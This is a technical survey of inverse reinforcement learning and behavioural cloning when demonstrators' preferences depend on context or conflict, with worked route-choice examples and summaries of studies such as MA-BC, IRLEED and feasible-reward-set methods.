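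Training has two stages, and both use comparisons instead of demonstrations. In the first, a person says in which of two situations the robot better respects a single named feature, such as distance from the stove. They can also call the two equal, which teaches the network what to ignore. For example, near and far are equally good when the stove is off. The network fits these answers with the logit formula for two options. In the second stage, the person says which of two situations they prefer overall, and the answers determine the weights. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues say the second stage could use demonstrations instead, but did not test this.

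The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features and two aspects of context, such as how hot the stove was and how full the cup was. Simulated people answered the questions. The rival methods learned a shared representation from up to 50 different sets of preferences, and the network had to learn the effects of context without help. Every method had the same number of first-stage questions, 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The researchers then taught each method ten new sets of preferences and measured how often it correctly predicted which of two situations the simulated person would prefer.

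When context affected one feature, calibrated features reached 75% to 86% accuracy after five preference questions, compared with 65% to 74% for the best rival. When context affected all three, the advantage after five questions shrank to 4 to 9 percentage points. The second comparison is fairer, because in the first the researchers gave their own method the information about which feature the context affected. Both comparisons also used simulated people whose true preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. The headline claim that the method needs a tenth as many preference questions for the same accuracy doesn't count the first-stage questions, though the rivals needed those too.

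Twelve real people then taught the robot how stove heat and utensil sharpness should affect its movements. They rated the results on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 with the raw features, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers.

The participants' descriptions suggest that context doesn't affect everyone's features in the same way. Seven of the twelve gave the same general rule for the stove, but the other five each wanted something different. One participant wanted the arm to avoid the space above the stove even when the stove was off. The adjustment for context can therefore be a matter of preference, and one learned from one person may not suit another. An adjustment for ice is safer to share between drivers if it measures the increase in crash rate rather than how nervous a driver feels.

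### Shanghai's taxis

A less structured way to model route choice is to give a neural network the road, the possible turns and the context, and have it learn how they combine. Zhao and Liang (2022) did this in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, using taxi trips recorded in Shanghai over six days in April 2015. The road network had 712 stretches. They left out trips of fewer than 15 stretches, because about 80% of those followed the shortest path, and kept 24,470 longer ones.

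The method trains two networks against each other. A generator proposes trips one turn at a time, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish the proposed turns from those of real drivers. The discriminator contains an estimate of the reward for each turn in each context, and the generator learns to maximize that reward. As the proposed trips become more realistic, the estimated reward should come closer to one that explains the drivers' choices. The method avoids the repeated planning of older IRL methods, but the generator must learn to reach the destination by trial and error.

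The researchers compared deep IRL with recursive logit, two models that choose among five candidate routes (one using a neural network), and two methods that imitate actions without recovering a reward (one of them behavioural cloning). Deep IRL made the best predictions. With 10,000 training trips, the edits needed to turn its predicted route into a real one between the same two points came to about 23% of the real route's length. It also did best on destinations absent from the training data. On those destinations, behavioural cloning did much worse than the other methods when trained on 100 or 1,000 trips, but about as well as deep IRL when both were trained on 10,000.

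Zhao and Liang's title refers to "context-dependent rewards", but in their main experiments the context was only the destination, described by features such as the remaining distance and number of turns. Without these features, the edits rose to 83% of the route's length, and many simulated taxis drove in circles. This shows that the generator needs information about the destination, but it isn't evidence that drivers weigh time and risk differently on different trips. Crash risk was not among the features, and Zhao and Liang left weather and time of day to future work.

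They did run one small test of differences between drivers, in which the network learned a short numerical description of each of the 50 drivers with the most trips. Edits fell from 24.5% to 22.3%, and the typical probability that the model gave to the route actually taken rose by about 40%. The gain is modest and was measured only on the drivers with the most data, and it is unclear from these results what the drivers disagreed about.

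### Rare contexts and overly flexible models

Every extra detail of context divides the data further. Four kinds of weather, 24 hours, five errands and the presence or absence of passengers make 960 combinations. A driver who makes two trips a day would need at least 480 days to encounter each one once.

A learner can cope by assuming that contexts have something in common. If weather, hour, errand and passengers each add their own amount to λ, 32 numbers can replace 960. But the model then can't represent a driver who is relaxed about ice and about passengers but very careful when the two coincide. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) instead presents a model that learns from unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks, and can then infer the reward for a new task of similar structure from a single demonstration. Such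 a model might need only one icy trip from a driver if it had already learned from other drivers how people tend to change on ice.

More data helps only if it covers the right contexts. Hudson and colleagues found that adding contexts helped their model learn how preferences depend on context, while adding trips within each context reduced the noise in what it observed there. A model therefore learns little about preferences on ice from thousands of trips in dry conditions. Calibrated features had a similar problem in contexts with few samples. The networks did not fully learn that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off, probably because the researchers drew stove heat at random from a continuous range and almost never drew zero. The problem did not appear in the study with real people, where heat took only a few fixed values.

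Any recommendation for a context the data never covered depends on the assumed rule. Belogolovsky and colleagues proved that if their linear rule holds, reusing the best policy from the nearest known context lowers performance by at most a constant times the distance between the two contexts. This is reassuring for a road that is slightly icier than usual, but much less so for a driver's first trip in snow, because the distance may be large and the rule may no longer hold.

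The opposite danger is a model flexible enough to fit any choice. If every trip has its own λ, some value will account for whichever route the driver took, so the model fits every record perfectly but can't predict tomorrow's route. A neural network given enough detail about the context can come close to this, because hardly any two trips share the same details. The cloned sepsis policy had this problem, and *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) notes the same tendency in policies trained with deep reinforcement learning.

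Testing on randomly chosen trips can miss the problem, since most will resemble trips in the training data. A harder test is to hold back whole contexts, such as every icy day, and compare the flexible model with one that keeps λ constant and changes only the risk scores. If the flexible model predicts the icy trips no better, there is no reason to believe that the driver's priorities changed. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* lists the response to tolls and closures among the core checks on a route model, alongside the probability the model gives to observed paths. Zhao and Liang simulated a closure and got plausible detours, but had no record of what drivers would really have done.

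## What goes wrong when conflicting demonstrations are pooled

Drivers can still disagree even when the records include the weather, the hour and the errand. On the same dry morning, the hurried driver in the example still takes route A and the cautious driver still takes route C. The easiest way to train on their trips is to pool them, which means merging the records into one dataset as if one person had produced them. Suppose the pool holds equal numbers of trips on A and C.

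### Fitting one driver to two people

Behavioural cloning learns how often each route occurs, so it takes A on half of its trips and C on the other half. Its trips average 25 minutes (the mean of 20 and 30), with a risk score of 3.5 (the mean of 6 and 1). Route B takes 23 minutes with a risk score of 3, so it is faster and less risky than the mixture, although it doesn't beat either A or C on both measures. Both drivers would be better off if the machine always took B. Feature matching gives the same result as behavioural cloning, because only an even mixture of A and C has those averages.

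Another approach is to estimate each driver's tradeoff rate and take the average. The mean is 2.75, the same rate as on the half-icy road, so the machine takes B, which neither driver demonstrated. The average gives no reason to choose B, because the result depends on the units. If the engineer had written the same preferences as units of risk per minute, the drivers' rates would be 2 and 0.2, with a mean of 1.1. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.91, and the machine would take A.

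Fitting the maximum entropy model sets two weights, u on minutes and v on risk.

1. The pool has as many trips on A as on C, so the two routes must have equal costs: 20u + 6v = 30u + v. This gives v = 2u.
2. With v = 2u, A and C each cost 32u, and B costs 29u.
3. Nobody took B, so B must cost more than the other two. But 29u is greater than 32u only if u is negative.
4. B's predicted share is 2.4% at u = −1 and 0.1% at u = −2. It never reaches zero, so the fit keeps improving as both weights fall without limit.

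Taken literally, these weights describe drivers who like delay and danger. The weights would still be negative if the pool included trips on B. Suppose each driver follows the exponential formula exactly, with sensible positive weights, and sometimes takes B. The pool is then 41% A, 11% B and 48% C, and the best single fit has weights of −0.45 on minutes and −0.88 on risk.

The signs flip because B is a good route. A route with a risk score of 3 on the straight line between A and C would take 26 minutes, but B takes only 23. Any positive weights that make A and C equally attractive therefore make B more attractive than either, so the model can fit people's avoidance of B only by reversing the signs.

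An engineer might forbid negative weights. With both weights at zero, the model assigns a third of the trips to each route and predicts averages of 24.3 minutes and 3.3 units of risk. The recorded averages are higher, at 25 and 3.5, so fitting would normally lower both weights, but the constraint prevents this. Because the likelihood has only one peak, zero for both weights is the best fit allowed. This fit implies that neither time nor safety matters, and it predicts that a third of the trips follow a route that nobody took.

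| Method | Routes taken | Average minutes | Average risk | Hurried driver's regret | Cautious driver's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the mixture | Half A, half C | 25 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Average the two λ values | B | 23 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Maximum entropy, any weights | Approaches half A, half C | 25 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Maximum entropy, no negative weights | One third each | 24.3 | 3.3 | 3 | 6 |

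The negative weights lead to worse choices on new roads than on the old ones. If the city opened a road that took 40 minutes with a risk score of 8, worse than all three routes on both features, a planner with weights of −0.45 and −0.88 would use it for more than 99.9% of trips. But if that road had always existed and nobody had taken it, the fit to equal numbers of A and C trips would have given small positive weights, about 0.08 on minutes and 0.16 on risk. The model would then predict B on 37% of trips and the 40-minute road on 5%. Real networks have many bad detours that nobody takes, so pooling demonstrations from them is more likely to make drivers seem to care little about time and risk than to make them seem to prefer slow, risky routes.

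### Averaging left and right

Unlike a route planner, which chooses between separate roads, a policy that controls a steering wheel can choose any angle, including one between two good answers. Suppose half of the demonstrators swerve 20 degrees left around an obstacle and half swerve 20 degrees right. Engineers often train such policies by regression, which minimises the average squared error of a single predicted action. Predicting either demonstrated angle gives an average squared error of 800, while predicting straight ahead gives 400, so the trained policy drives into the obstacle.

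In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four simulated navigation tasks of this kind, with 2 to 16 valid ways around the obstacles. The regression policy took the invalid average path on all four and never succeeded. It also had a 0% success rate on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in either of two ways.

The usual remedy is a policy that can represent several actions, or modes, for the same situation. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, so different noise can lead to different actions. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) trained policies on 34 simulated urban routes without telling them which way to turn at intersections. The regression policy repeated the same path whenever it started from the same place. A plain diffusion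 policy varied its path but drove less reliably, averaging 52 simulator distance units at its best checkpoint, compared with 125 for regression. Adding a regression loss during training, while keeping diffusion for driving, raised the average to 305. Machado and Antonelo did not measure route diversity, so the evidence that this hybrid chose different turns comes from selected pictures of its routes.

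A policy that can represent two modes will not necessarily learn both. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a robot turns a T-shaped block through 180 degrees, clockwise or anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so each training batch was split evenly between the two directions. They trained ten diffusion policies from different random starting points. Each policy nearly always turned the block the same way, in 97.6% of runs on average, but that direction varied from policy to policy. Their remedy matches noise samples to similar actions during training, so that each direction keeps its own region of noise. In three simulated tasks with two modes, this made the rarer mode 6 to 14.6 times as common.

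Good results on standard robot benchmarks are weak evidence that a policy can handle conflicting demonstrations, because most of these benchmarks contain little conflict. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with generative policies, such as diffusion, on 28 benchmarks. With the same network designs, the generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks. Replacing their sampled actions with the average of 64 samples barely reduced success, although averaging should hurt performance if the samples fall into separate modes. Datres and colleagues estimated that demonstrations in five common simulated benchmarks contain between 1.0 and 1.2 modes per situation.

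Learning every mode also doesn't guarantee success, and it isn't always necessary. On the two navigation tasks with 16 modes, policies that covered nearly all of them succeeded on only 37% to 52% of runs, partly because some of their paths fell between valid ones. In the tissue task, a policy that had collapsed to one way of grasping succeeded 85% of the time.

That collapsed policy did well because either grasp finishes the job, but the hurried and the cautious driver want different routes. A perfect multimodal policy trained on their pooled trips takes A half the time and C half the time, which is the mixture that B dominates. A policy that collapses to one mode gives one driver their best route and the other their worst, and which driver it favors may depend on the random start of training. An expressive model can keep A and C separate, but it still needs information about whose preferences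 to follow on a given trip.

### A loss that more data cannot remove

Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) proved in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* that pooled cloning can stay far from the Pareto front no matter how much data it has. In their setting, every action earns a reward between 0 and 1 on each of several objectives. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ). A policy's return on an objective is its expected total discounted reward. An expert is a demonstrator whose policy lies on the Pareto front.

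Their proof uses one state that never changes and three actions:

| Action | Reward on objective 1 | Reward on objective 2 | Demonstrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | Expert 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | Expert 2 |
| Third | 5/6 | 5/6 | Nobody |

With equal data from the two experts, pooled cloning takes each expert's action half the time and earns 1/2 per step on both objectives. The third action earns 5/6 per step on both, so always taking it gives a return that is higher by 1/(3(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100, pooled cloning gets 50 on each objective and the third action gets 83.3. More demonstrations in the same proportions don't close this gap, because the cloned policy still splits evenly between the two experts' actions.

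The third action corresponds to route B. Neither expert takes it, so no cloning method could discover it from these data. But a learner can still stay on the front by copying either expert alone.

The theorem proves that such a task exists, but not that pooling always fails. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues show that some mixtures lie on the front, using Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine is penalized for every step and more valuable treasures are further away. They pooled demonstrations from an expert who saved time and one who sought the most valuable treasure. The cloned policy acted at random wherever the experts had conflicted and fell well inside the front. The nearest policy on the front was also random, but only at one location, where it chose between two adjacent treasures.

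A Y-shaped maze shows the harm in choosing at random repeatedly. One expert wants the gold at the end of the right branch, and the other wants the gem at the end of the left. Each step in the stem has a 10% chance of ending the episode with nothing, so both experts hurry up it. A single coin toss at the fork would do no harm, since getting the gold half the time and the gem half the time is a point on the Pareto front. But episodes can also start inside a branch, where one expert carries on and the other turns back. A pooled policy can therefore wander back and forth across the fork, facing the 10% risk each time.

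### Training each expert alone

Cloning each expert separately avoids mixing, but it wastes data. A learner has no data on what an expert does in states missing from that expert's demonstrations, so it needs enough demonstrations to cover the states that matter. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives an error bound for cloning that is proportional to the number of states divided by the number of demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves lower bounds that apply to any learner. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues conclude from these lower bounds that each expert's dataset must grow in proportion to the total number of states.

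Sharing data could reduce this requirement if experts with different priorities still act alike in most states. The paper's first theorem gives some reason to expect this. Two policies are neighbours on the front if, for some set of weights, both are optimal and their returns are the two ends of the set of best returns. If two neighbours differ in k states, the first can be turned into the second by changing what it does in one state at a time, and every policy along the way also lies on the front.

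Since both policies are optimal under the same weights, each policy's action is a best action in every state. Any policy that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest is therefore also optimal under those weights. In the invented example, A and B are neighbours because they tie at λ = 1, and B and C are neighbours because they tie at λ = 3.5. A and C are not neighbours because they tie only at λ = 2, where B is better than both.

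Li, Ju and Shroff proved earlier, in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), that neighbouring policies almost always differ in only one state. Exceptions have probability zero if rewards and transitions come from a continuous range, but they occur in grid worlds with simple whole-number rewards, where different policies can earn exactly the same returns. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found exceptions in Deep Sea Treasure, and their theorem covers these cases.

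Neither theorem limits how much two distant experts can disagree, because a chain of many neighbours, each differing from the previous one in its action at a single state, can connect two policies that act differently almost everywhere. How much the hurried and the cautious driver have in common therefore has to be measured from their data.

### How MA-BC shares data

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call their algorithm Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning, or MA-BC. It works as follows:

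1. Take a separate dataset for each expert, listing states and the actions the expert took in them.
2. Find the diverging states, where two experts' records show different actions.
3. Remove every record of those states from the pooled data. What remains is the common dataset.
4. For each expert, combine that expert's full dataset with the common dataset, and train a policy on the result by behavioural cloning.
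5. Return one policy per expert.

Suppose the hurried and the cautious driver leave home along the same streets, then part at the junction where A and C divide. MA-BC keeps their turns at that junction separate and shares everything they did before it. It also shares records from streets that only one of them used, since nothing in the data contradicts those records. Each learned policy uses the driver's own action where there is one, another driver's action where only others have been, and a random action where nobody has been.

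The paper's main theorem bounds the expected loss in return for each expert:

loss ≤ [C × (common states) / N + (diverging states) / Nₑ] / (e(1−γ)²)

In this formula, N is the number of records from all experts, Nₑ is the number from the expert in question, and e is the constant, about 2.718. Common states here are those where the experts' policies agree, whether or not that agreement appears in the data. The loss is the largest shortfall on any objective compared with the expert's own policy.

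The bound depends on how often an expert visits states that are missing from the records. If a state makes up a share p of an expert's steps, the chance that N independent records all miss it is (1−p)ᴺ. Missing a state matters more when the expert visits it often, but such a state is also less likely to be missed. The product, p(1−p)ᴺ, is at most 1/(eN) for any p. Summing over the states gives the two fractions, and dividing by (1−γ)² converts wrong actions into lost return.

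C measures how useful the other experts' data are, and a lower C means they are more useful. It is the largest value, across the common states, of the share of this expert's steps spent in a state divided by the share of pooled records from that state. If all experts visit each common state at the same rate, C is 1. If the other experts never visit some common state that this expert uses, C rises to N/Nₑ, and the bound is no better than the one for training on this expert's data alone.

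Suppose there are 1,000 states, 50 of them diverging, with 10,000 records per expert and C = 1. Leaving out the factor e(1−γ)², the bound for separate training is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. With two experts, MA-BC reduces it to 950/20,000 + 50/10,000, or 0.0525. With twenty experts and the same 50 diverging states, it falls to just under 0.01. Two drivers with equally many records who cover the same roads can therefore at most halve the bound. Larger reductions occur when there are many drivers, or when pooling helps a driver who has few records.

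A matching lower bound shows that no other method can do much better in the worst case. In the proof, two experts share one set of states, and each also has a private set. Some of these states are rare, and a wrong action in any rare state ends all further reward. If a rare state is missing from the data, the learner has to guess between two actions. Any offline method that returns a policy for each expert must therefore lose at least a constant times the same two fractions, up to a cap, on some task of this kind. The bound depends on requiring one policy per expert, because someone who wanted only one policy on the front could clone the expert with the most data and ignore the others.

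### What the experiments measured

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested MA-BC on Deep Sea Treasure, the Y-shaped maze and Resource Gathering, in which an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies. Each test used two experts with extreme priorities, and the results are averages over 100 trials. In all three, pooled cloning did not converge to the Pareto front as the data grew. Separate cloning reached it, and MA-BC reached it with less data. In Deep Sea Treasure and Resource Gathering, the advantage of MA-BC grew when the researchers made the starting positions more random, which caused the experts to visit more of the same states.

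The score in these tests was the distance to the nearest part of the front, as a fraction of each objective's range. It does not measure whether a policy suits its own expert. For example, giving the hurried driver route C would score zero, the best possible score, despite a regret of 7.5. The theorem compares each policy with its own expert, but the published curves do not.

The main weakness of sharing is that MA-BC treats the absence of an observed conflict as agreement, and only more demonstrations can correct the resulting errors. With five trajectories from each expert in Deep Sea Treasure, MA-BC used many of the treasure-seeking expert's moves in the time-saving policy, and at four locations these moves led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trajectories from each, the time-saving expert had visited three of those four locations, which revealed the conflict, and MA-BC used that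 expert's own moves there instead. Similarly, a new policy for the cautious driver might include the hurried driver's shortcuts in any part of town where the cautious driver has no recorded trips.

Another version of MA-BC learns to fly a simulated drone from one expert who flies fast and another who saves energy. Two continuous flights almost never pass through exactly the same state, so it shares records from states within a chosen distance if the actions are similar enough. A large distance helped when data were scarce, but the best distance shrank as the number of samples rose from 40 to 100, because more data does not correct small errors in the borrowed actions. This version has no guarantee, and it used the experts' true control rules, which a real learner would not have, to decide how similar two actions had to be.

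### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that every expert is on the Pareto front and, in its main form, always takes the same action in the same state. The paper extends the argument to experts who choose at random among actions that are equally good by their own weights. Missed turns are different because they are not good by anyone's weights. If a driver slips on 1% of visits to a junction, then 100 visits have a 63% chance of including at least one slip. When another driver's records show the correct turn, one slip makes MA-BC treat the junction as a disagreement and stop sharing records from it. This does little harm at a busy junction, where each driver has plenty of records. A mistake does more harm on a quiet road that only one driver has used, because MA-BC passes it on to everyone else.

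MA-BC also requires each record to be labelled with the expert who made it. For unlabelled records, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose first finding every state where the data contain more than one action. They then link two actions from these states whenever the same record includes both, and treat each connected group of actions as one expert. If there are K such states, and any one record provides a given link with probability at least p, the chance that the necessary chain of links is incomplete after N records is at most (K−1)(1−p)ᴺ. With 10 such states and p = 0.01, that bound is 44% for 300 records and 0.04% for 1,000.

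This works only if every pair of experts acts differently at every diverging state. That is true by definition with two experts, but two of three drivers might make the same turn at some diverging junction, which would merge their groups. Removing this condition would require solving a much harder problem for which no fast general method is known. Even with only two drivers, if the hurried driver once makes the cautious driver's turn at one junction and their own usual turn at the next, the two groups merge and MA-BC pools the demonstrations again.

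Hidden context can make the method fail even when every trip is labeled with its driver. If nobody recorded the weather, cloning only the changeable driver from equal numbers of dry and icy trips gives the same dominated mixture of A and C as before. The paper's argument for random experts does not help, because no single λ makes both A and C best.

Recording the weather prevents that mixture, since a dry junction and an icy one become separate states. But it can hide real disagreement. If the hurried driver's records all come from dry days and the cautious driver's from icy ones, the two drivers never appear in the same state. MA-BC therefore detects no conflict and trains the cautious driver's policy to take A in dry weather.

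The state must also include the destination. The Shanghai taxi network has 712 stretches of road, which gives about 507,000 combinations of current position and destination, without counting the weather. Two drivers on a network of that size will often have no exact state in common, so a practical version would need a rule for which trips are similar enough to compare.

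## Telling a different preference from a worse performance

MA-BC treats any difference between two drivers' turns as a disagreement, even if one of them missed the turn. A driver on the slow route C may value safety, may not know that the faster roads exist, or may have meant to take one of them. The recommendation depends on which of these is true. Someone who values safety should stay on C, while someone in a hurry should hear about A.

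Observing more trips helps with missed turns, because a driver who aims for A and occasionally slips will still take A most of the time. It doesn't help with ignorance, because a hurried driver who has never heard of A or B takes C every day, just as the cautious driver does.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One part is a reward, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, and it includes the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses. A learner observes only the behaviour that the two produce together. For a driver who always takes C, all of these pairs fit:

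| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | Best route for this driver |
|---|---|---|
| Less time and risk, λ = 5 | Takes the lowest-cost route | C |
| Less time and risk, λ = 0.5 | Takes the lowest-cost route they know, and knows only C | A |
| Less time and risk, λ = 0.5 | Takes the highest-cost route | A |
| More time and risk, at the weights for λ = 5 | Takes the route they like least | A |
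| Nothing in particular | Takes C out of habit | Any |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner (a rule that turns rewards into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. They assumed that the learner already knew what the person would do in every situation, so more data could not help. They also applied an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner follows, some reward that fits the behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

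IRL has a milder ambiguity even when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour determines the reward only up to an adjustment that depends on the situation. For example, adding ten minutes to every route between the same two places doesn't change which route someone chooses. If the demonstrator is optimal, observing them in enough different environments can remove much of this ambiguity, but the observations cannot rule out a planner that makes mistakes in all of those environments.

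A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found someone's preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a method that always fits, which is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. If a driver takes A on eight trips out of ten and B on two, the rewards are −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. These rewards reproduce the record exactly, but they don't include travel time or risk, so they can't be used to predict whether the driver would take a new road.

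Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to that length, so the driver who loves danger and always takes the least-liked route is about as simple as the cautious driver. The driver with no wants may be simpler than either, since the program needs only the behaviour and an instruction to ignore the reward. A realistic account of a person must also specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that realistic accounts are more complex and supported this with informal arguments. The whole comparison assumes a reasonable programming language.

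People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because they can't be learned from observing behaviour. A mild assumption is enough to rule out the explanation that a driver loves danger but avoids it. Separating the first two rows of the table is harder, because a cautious driver and a hurried one who doesn't know the roads are both ordinary people.

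*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions on how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model of behaviour before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Most methods for mixed demonstrators also assume that everyone shares one reward, which is a stronger assumption than those models make.

### One goal and a skill level for each person

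Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, call their method IRLEED. It gives all demonstrators one shared reward, and gives each person a deviation from it and a precision, which is the inverse of the temperature in the earlier route model. With the weight on minutes fixed at 1, the model for driver i is:

P(route) ∝ exp(−precisionᵢ × [minutes + (λ + deviationᵢ) × crash risk]).

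The learner adjusts each driver's deviation until the predicted trips match that driver's average features. It adjusts the shared weights using every driver's mismatches, with more precise drivers having more influence. This approach can represent both a driver with a consistent bias and an erratic one.

But the trips determine only the sum of λ and the deviation. For the two invented drivers, a shared λ of 0.5 with deviations of 0 and 4.5 fits as well as a shared λ of 5 with deviations of −4.5 and 0. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only best fit, and that the basic loss allows a shared reward of zero with a completely separate reward for each person. They therefore penalise large deviations. For the two drivers, a squared penalty would give a shared λ of 2.75, so the machine would take B, and the model would class both drivers as biased by 2.25.

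IRLEED works well when the deviations are errors. In a simulated grid with five demonstrators, Beliaev and Pedarsani tested 121 combinations of precision and bias, and IRLEED improved on ordinary maximum entropy IRL by 30.3% on average. In a simulated lunar landing task with erratic and biased demonstrators, it earned 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 for the same algorithm without the skill model. The researchers created these demonstrators by disturbing a single correct standard, so the tests could not show what happens when people want different things.

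Pan and colleagues, who also assume one optimal policy, estimate skill without a model of costs. They train a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and use the differences between demonstrators to score how likely the action is to be optimal. They then re-estimate each person's expertise from these scores and repeat the process. When expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the network classified over 99.9% of actions correctly, and the final policies earned at least twice the reward of every competing method that had no information about which data were good. When all expertise levels lay between 0.05 and 0.15, only 43% to 79% of the actions the network marked as optimal were optimal. Further training with the learner's own practice raised this to 88% to 99.9%.

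The scores can also come out backwards, so that an expertise of 0.9 appears as 0.1. Pan and colleagues correct this by asking an expert to check five actions, and find that checking only one works about as well. On the invented routes, the data fit equally well if the hurried driver has an expertise of 1 and the cautious driver 0, or the reverse, so the person who does the check would determine which driver is scored as the expert.

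### A declared limit on each demonstrator's mistakes

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid choosing a single reward at the start. An engineer declares a bound ε on each demonstrator's suboptimality, meaning the most that their policy could fall short of the best one. The feasible reward set for demonstrator k is then

{ all rewards for which (best possible return) − (return of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ },

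and the joint set contains the rewards that belong to every demonstrator's set. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, since otherwise shrinking them all towards zero would satisfy any bound. In the route example, fixing the weight on minutes at 1 does the same job, and the bounds are in minutes.

Suppose two drivers share λ = 0.5. One always takes A, and the engineer correctly declares a regret bound of zero, which leaves every λ from 0 to 1 possible. The other doesn't know about A and always takes B, at a true regret of 1.5. With a declared bound of 1.5, the second driver's trips exclude any λ below 0.5, because B's regret would then exceed the bound. Together, the two drivers' trips leave λ between 0.5 and 1. The second driver's poor choices help narrow down the shared preference because the engineer knows how large their regret is.

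Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues proved that the set shrinks exactly when the declared bound is smaller than the new demonstrator's worst shortfall under any reward still in the set. Here that worst shortfall is 3, at λ = 0, so a bound of 3 or more would have removed nothing. A bound that is too tight is worse because it can exclude the true reward. Declaring a bound of 1 for the driver on B would leave only λ between 0.67 and 1, but the true value is 0.5.

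Kim and colleagues therefore assume that no declared bound excludes a correct reward. Under this assumption, they prove two results about the gap, which is the most that the truly optimal policy falls short under any reward left in the set.

The first result covers demonstrators who are good on average. A policy's occupancy is the share of its time that it spends on each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting less. For any weighted average of the demonstrators, the gap is at most the distance between their average occupancy and the optimal policy's, plus their average bound. The gap must therefore be small if some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average bound.

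The second result doesn't need a good demonstrator. Suppose the optimal policy under a wrong reward falls short by more than δ. Suppose also that, for some correct reward, a demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of their declared bound ε, and that switching to the wrong reward puts this demonstrator even further behind the optimal policy. Their total shortfall under the wrong reward is then more than δ + (ε − δ) = ε, which exceeds the bound and rules out that reward. If there is such a demonstrator for every such wrong reward, the gap is at most δ. This condition is demanding because the engineer has to know some people's shortfalls almost exactly.

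The experiments closely match the case of a driver who doesn't know the fast road. A 20-by-20 grid had 20 portals that served as shortcuts, and demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know. The table shows the shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
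| Each new one knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, no demonstrator performed well, but each shortcut was known to at least one of them. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved, because it mostly rewarded the long detours that nearly everyone took. The researchers declared the same bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, which suggests that the method can work with rough bounds in practice.

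They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge chains of arithmetic operations. Each of the five demonstrators used one operation correctly and got the other four wrong. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% of the time with all five. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. In both experiments all the demonstrators had the same goal, so it made sense to pool their knowledge.

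### The same goal with a different horizon

People can also share a goal but differ in how far ahead they look. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that all demonstrators have the same reward but that each has a separate, unknown discount factor γ. In their example, taking patients off ventilators more aggressively implies putting more weight on immediate changes in the patients' condition.

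This assumption helps most when there are several demonstrators. With K demonstrators, the usual equations number K × situations × actions, and the unknowns number (K + 1) × situations. Each extra demonstrator adds more equations than unknowns when each situation offers more than one action. In a toy task with two demonstrators, Yao and colleagues tried various pairs of discount factors and, for every pair, found a reward that reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. With three demonstrators, they found such a reward only for the true discount factors. However, one of their two algorithms recovered the order of the discount factors but not their values.

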